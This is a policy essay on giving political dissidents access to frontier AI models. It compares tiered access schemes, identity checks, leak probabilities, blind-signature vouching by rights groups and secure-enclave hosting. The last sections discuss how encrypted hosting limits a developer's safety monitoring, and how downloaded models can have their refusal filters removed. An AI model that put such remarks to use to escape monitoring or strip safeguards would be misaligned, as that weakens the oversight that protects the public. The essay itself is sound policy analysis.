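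*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, divides models into three zones. Developers would publish models in the green zone and suspend the release of those in the red zone. For models in the yellow zone, they could release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding whether to release its weights. The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because publishing a model gives it to amateurs, professional hackers and governments at once.

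The framework also points to sites such as Hugging Face, which could still check users' identities after a developer publishes a model. This may be sensible for a model that can break into companies' computer systems. If the sites checked everyone, however, a person in Tehran would have to show a passport to download a translation model.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign:

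- *AI for Learning* covers deliberately limited models. Their weights can be open, and people can use them anonymously.
- *AI for Exploration* covers stronger models for research and business. Users register, and the checks on their identity and use become stricter as the models become more capable.
- *Full-Scale Frontier AI* covers the strongest models. Only vetted organisations can use them, the developer keeps the weights, and the host logs all use.

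Toh and Jain score a system on its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in the field where it works, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest score decides the tier. This could put some ordinary activist tools in the top tier. Suppose a rights group connects a modest model to an agent that sorts files and sends email for days without supervision. The model might belong in the learning tier on capability alone, but Toh and Jain's autonomy scale rates agents that act for long periods with delegated authority towards the top. The group would then have to identify itself and let someone record its work, even though its agent could not hack anything difficult.

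Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes releasing a model in steps, each preparing people for the next. Defenders would first use a hosted model to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. Next, the public would get monitored access, and the company would publish the weights only if the evidence from the earlier steps supported it. The company admits that it has not settled how much evidence it would need to move to the next step, or what should make it stop.

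A dissident could use a model at the start of this sequence only if the company counted them as a defender, and they could not use it privately until the end.

### How quickly a restricted file leaks

Suppose a developer gives a model file to a number of approved people, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it through malice, carelessness or theft. If their chances are independent, the probability that nobody leaks it is 0.995 multiplied by itself once for each person. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

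1 − (1 − 0.005)^n, where n is the number of people.

For 1,000 people, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.995^1000, or about 0.007, so the chance of a leak is about 99%. The table also gives results for people who are ten times as careful.

| People with the file | Each has a 0.5% chance of leaking | Each has a 0.05% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11% | 1% |
| 50 | 22% | 2% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
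| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

To keep the risk of a leak below 5% with 1,000 people, a developer would need each person to have less than about a one in 19,500 chance of leaking the file. The 0.5% figure is invented, and known leaks cannot be used to estimate the real rate because restricted releases that do not leak seldom make the news.

People's chances of leaking the file are not really independent either. If all 1,000 kept it on the same badly protected server, one break-in could expose every copy, but there would be far fewer separate ways for the file to leak. With the same 0.5% risk per person, shared causes like this bring the chance of at least one leak below 99%. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks the file or nobody does, the chance is only 0.5%.

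The 0.5% figure is probably too low for dissidents, because police who seize a laptop get the model on it. A security service can also send someone to apply while posing as an activist. In both cases, the state gets a copy even if nobody puts the file online.

There is little reason to restrict downloads of a harmless model. If a model will stay dangerous for years, it will probably leak in that time from any programme large enough to help many dissidents. Restricted downloads therefore make most sense for a small group, or for a model whose danger will soon fall, for example because software makers are repairing the flaws it can find.

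### Who identity checks leave out

Anthropic already requires some Claude users to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, they need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the ID and the selfie.

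These requirements are ordinary for a bank customer in London but much harder to meet for someone whose government has taken away their passport, or for a refugee who left without one. A check that depends on government documents lets a government decide which of its critics can pass. In September 2023, Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so Belarusian exiles must risk arrest by going home to replace an expired one.

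People who do have documents face a different problem, because an Iranian passport suggests that the applicant lives in a country the company does not serve. Identity checks also make it easier to exclude people by nationality. If Anthropic had verified all its users before the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June, it could have kept the model available to Americans and cut off everyone else, including exiled activists.

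Identity records are a risk too. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who had attacked a contractor may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' IDs. A similar leak from a programme for dissidents would give a government a list of names with photographs. Even a small risk of a leak could put people off. Many of the Beijing students never activated their free circumvention tool, even though they didn't have to show a passport.

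Many dissidents would also fail checks on their professional affiliation. A programme for "credentialed researchers" expects applicants to have an employer or university, but an election monitor in a dictatorship may work for a group that the state refuses to register.

Supporters of identity checks can reasonably reply that dissidents seldom need the abilities that justify the checks, so they could use weaker models anonymously, as Toh and Jain suggest. Showing a passport to an American company is also much safer than showing it to the Iranian police, and verifying your identity once to download a model reveals much less than having an ordinary chatbot account.

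This reply works if developers apply the checks only to models that meet a clear threshold for danger. It becomes weaker if they lower that threshold to include agents that send email, or if hosting sites check everyone who downloads anything. It also does not work for the few defenders against government spyware who need the strongest models. Those who work abroad for an established organisation can apply to the companies' programmes, but their colleagues inside the country usually cannot do so safely.

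### Five designs compared

A design that helps dissidents should let them stay anonymous and keep working during an internet shutdown. It should also limit what attackers gain, even after something leaks.

| Design | Can a dissident use it without revealing their identity? | Does it work when the network is cut? | Does it survive a leak? | What hazard does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights after a delay | Yes, after the delay | Yes, on a large enough computer | A leak ends the delay early | Everything the model can do, but later |
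| Publish small models and withhold large ones | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone steals a large model | Only what the small models can do |
| Let verified users download the weights | No | Yes, after the download | No | Everything the model can do, once one copy escapes |
| Let a rights group vouch for users | Yes, from the developer, but the group may know them | Only if they download the model | Only if the developer hosts the model | Same as verified downloads, or less if hosted |
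| Host the model so that the host cannot read queries | Mostly, with an anonymous account and a VPN | No | Yes, because users never get the weights | Misuse that the host cannot see |

*Publishing after a delay* does dissidents little harm. A model that helps with legal documents in March will still do so in September. The benefit for everyone else depends on whether defenders use the time. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. A delay of a few weeks may protect browsers that update themselves, but probably not hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years. It does even less to protect people from a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

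Rivals also limit how long a delay can work. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. About ten weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Anthropic has since compared to Mythos Preview.

Publishing small models and withholding large ones suits offline users best, because their devices have too little memory for the large ones. Several companies already do something similar. OpenAI, for example, publishes its gpt-oss models but not GPT-6 Astra. Dissidents get privacy and can keep working during an internet shutdown, while attackers don't get the weights most useful for difficult computer break-ins.

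File size is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because small models keep improving. A developer would still need to filter each model's training data and test the model with its refusals removed. This design also would not stop propaganda like CopyCop's, which small models can already write.

If every company withheld the weights of its large models, independent companies could no longer run those models for dissidents who do not trust the developer. If only American companies withheld them, the large open-weight models left would be Chinese.

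*Downloads for verified users* are a poor fit for dissidents. Dissidents would have to give their names, though they have the most to fear from being identified, and a programme with enough users to help them would probably leak the model. Verified downloads may work well for a few dozen university laboratories that study a model's safety, because the researchers there have employers, secure computers and careers to lose.

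Access through a rights group could remove the need for a passport check. A group such as the Human Rights Foundation already knows some activists through its training camps and could vouch for them to a developer. No developer seems to have tried this with model weights, but the early version of Psiphon worked similarly, with users getting their login from someone who knew them.

The group would not even have to give the developer a name. David Chaum, a cryptographer, described a suitable method, the blind signature, in the early 1980s. The group publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The activist's computer then gets an anonymous token in three steps, with all the arithmetic done on remainders after dividing by N:

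1. It picks a random token m and a random disguise r, and sends the group m × r^e.
2. The group checks that it knows the activist, raises this number to the power d and sends back the result, which equals m^d × r.
3. The computer divides by r. This leaves m^d, a valid signature on a token that the group has never seen.

The activist shows the token and signature to the developer, who can check that the group vouched for someone. Even if the developer and the group compared their records, they could not tell who it was.

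The anonymity that protects activists also protects anyone who leaks the model. The developer could mark each copy, but the marks would identify a leaker only if someone kept a list of who received which copy, and that list would be valuable to any intelligence service. The marks could also endanger users, because police who found a marked file on a laptop might learn that its owner belonged to a programme for activists.

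These problems mostly disappear if the group vouches for accounts on a hosted service instead of downloads. The developer can then cancel a misused token without knowing whose it is. But a group can vouch only for people it knows or can check, so a student in Shiraz with no contacts abroad would be left out. Rights groups would also have to judge who is a genuine dissident, including among people whose politics they dislike.

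*Hosting a model so that the host cannot read queries* usually relies on secure enclaves, which the Human Rights Foundation recommends. When the enclave starts, the server's chip computes a short code from the software inside it and signs it with a key built into the chip. The user's app checks the signature and compares the code with one for software that outsiders have inspected. If they match, the app encrypts the question so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The model runs inside the enclave, which encrypts the answer before sending it back.

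A court can order the host to hand over its data, but the host has only encrypted text. If a government forced the host to install software that copied users' questions, a well-designed app would detect the changed code and refuse to connect.

Users still have to trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break into leading enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This weakness matters less if the server is in Canada and the user is hiding from police in Burma. Computing directly on encrypted text would remove the need to trust the chip, but it is still far too slow for large models.

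A host that cannot read its users' conversations cannot see plans for a protest or for a ransomware attack. OpenAI would not have caught the user linked to Chinese law enforcement if its service had worked this way. The host can still put a filter inside the enclave to refuse dangerous requests, and can block an account after repeated refusals without anyone reading the requests. Unlike people who download a model, these users cannot remove the filter. But if someone found a new way past it, nobody at the company would notice.

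Developers are more likely to accept this loss for a moderately capable model than for their strongest models, on which they have been collecting more information. Anthropic keeps questions and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days to monitor safety, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

An enclave does not help when the network is down, and a government can block it like any other website. A small published model still works then. The woman planning a march could use a stronger model in an enclave while she has a connection, signing in with a token from a rights group instead of a name and bank card, and keep a small model on her laptop for when the government cuts the internet. Neither would give her, or anyone posing as her, a model that can break into well-defended systems.
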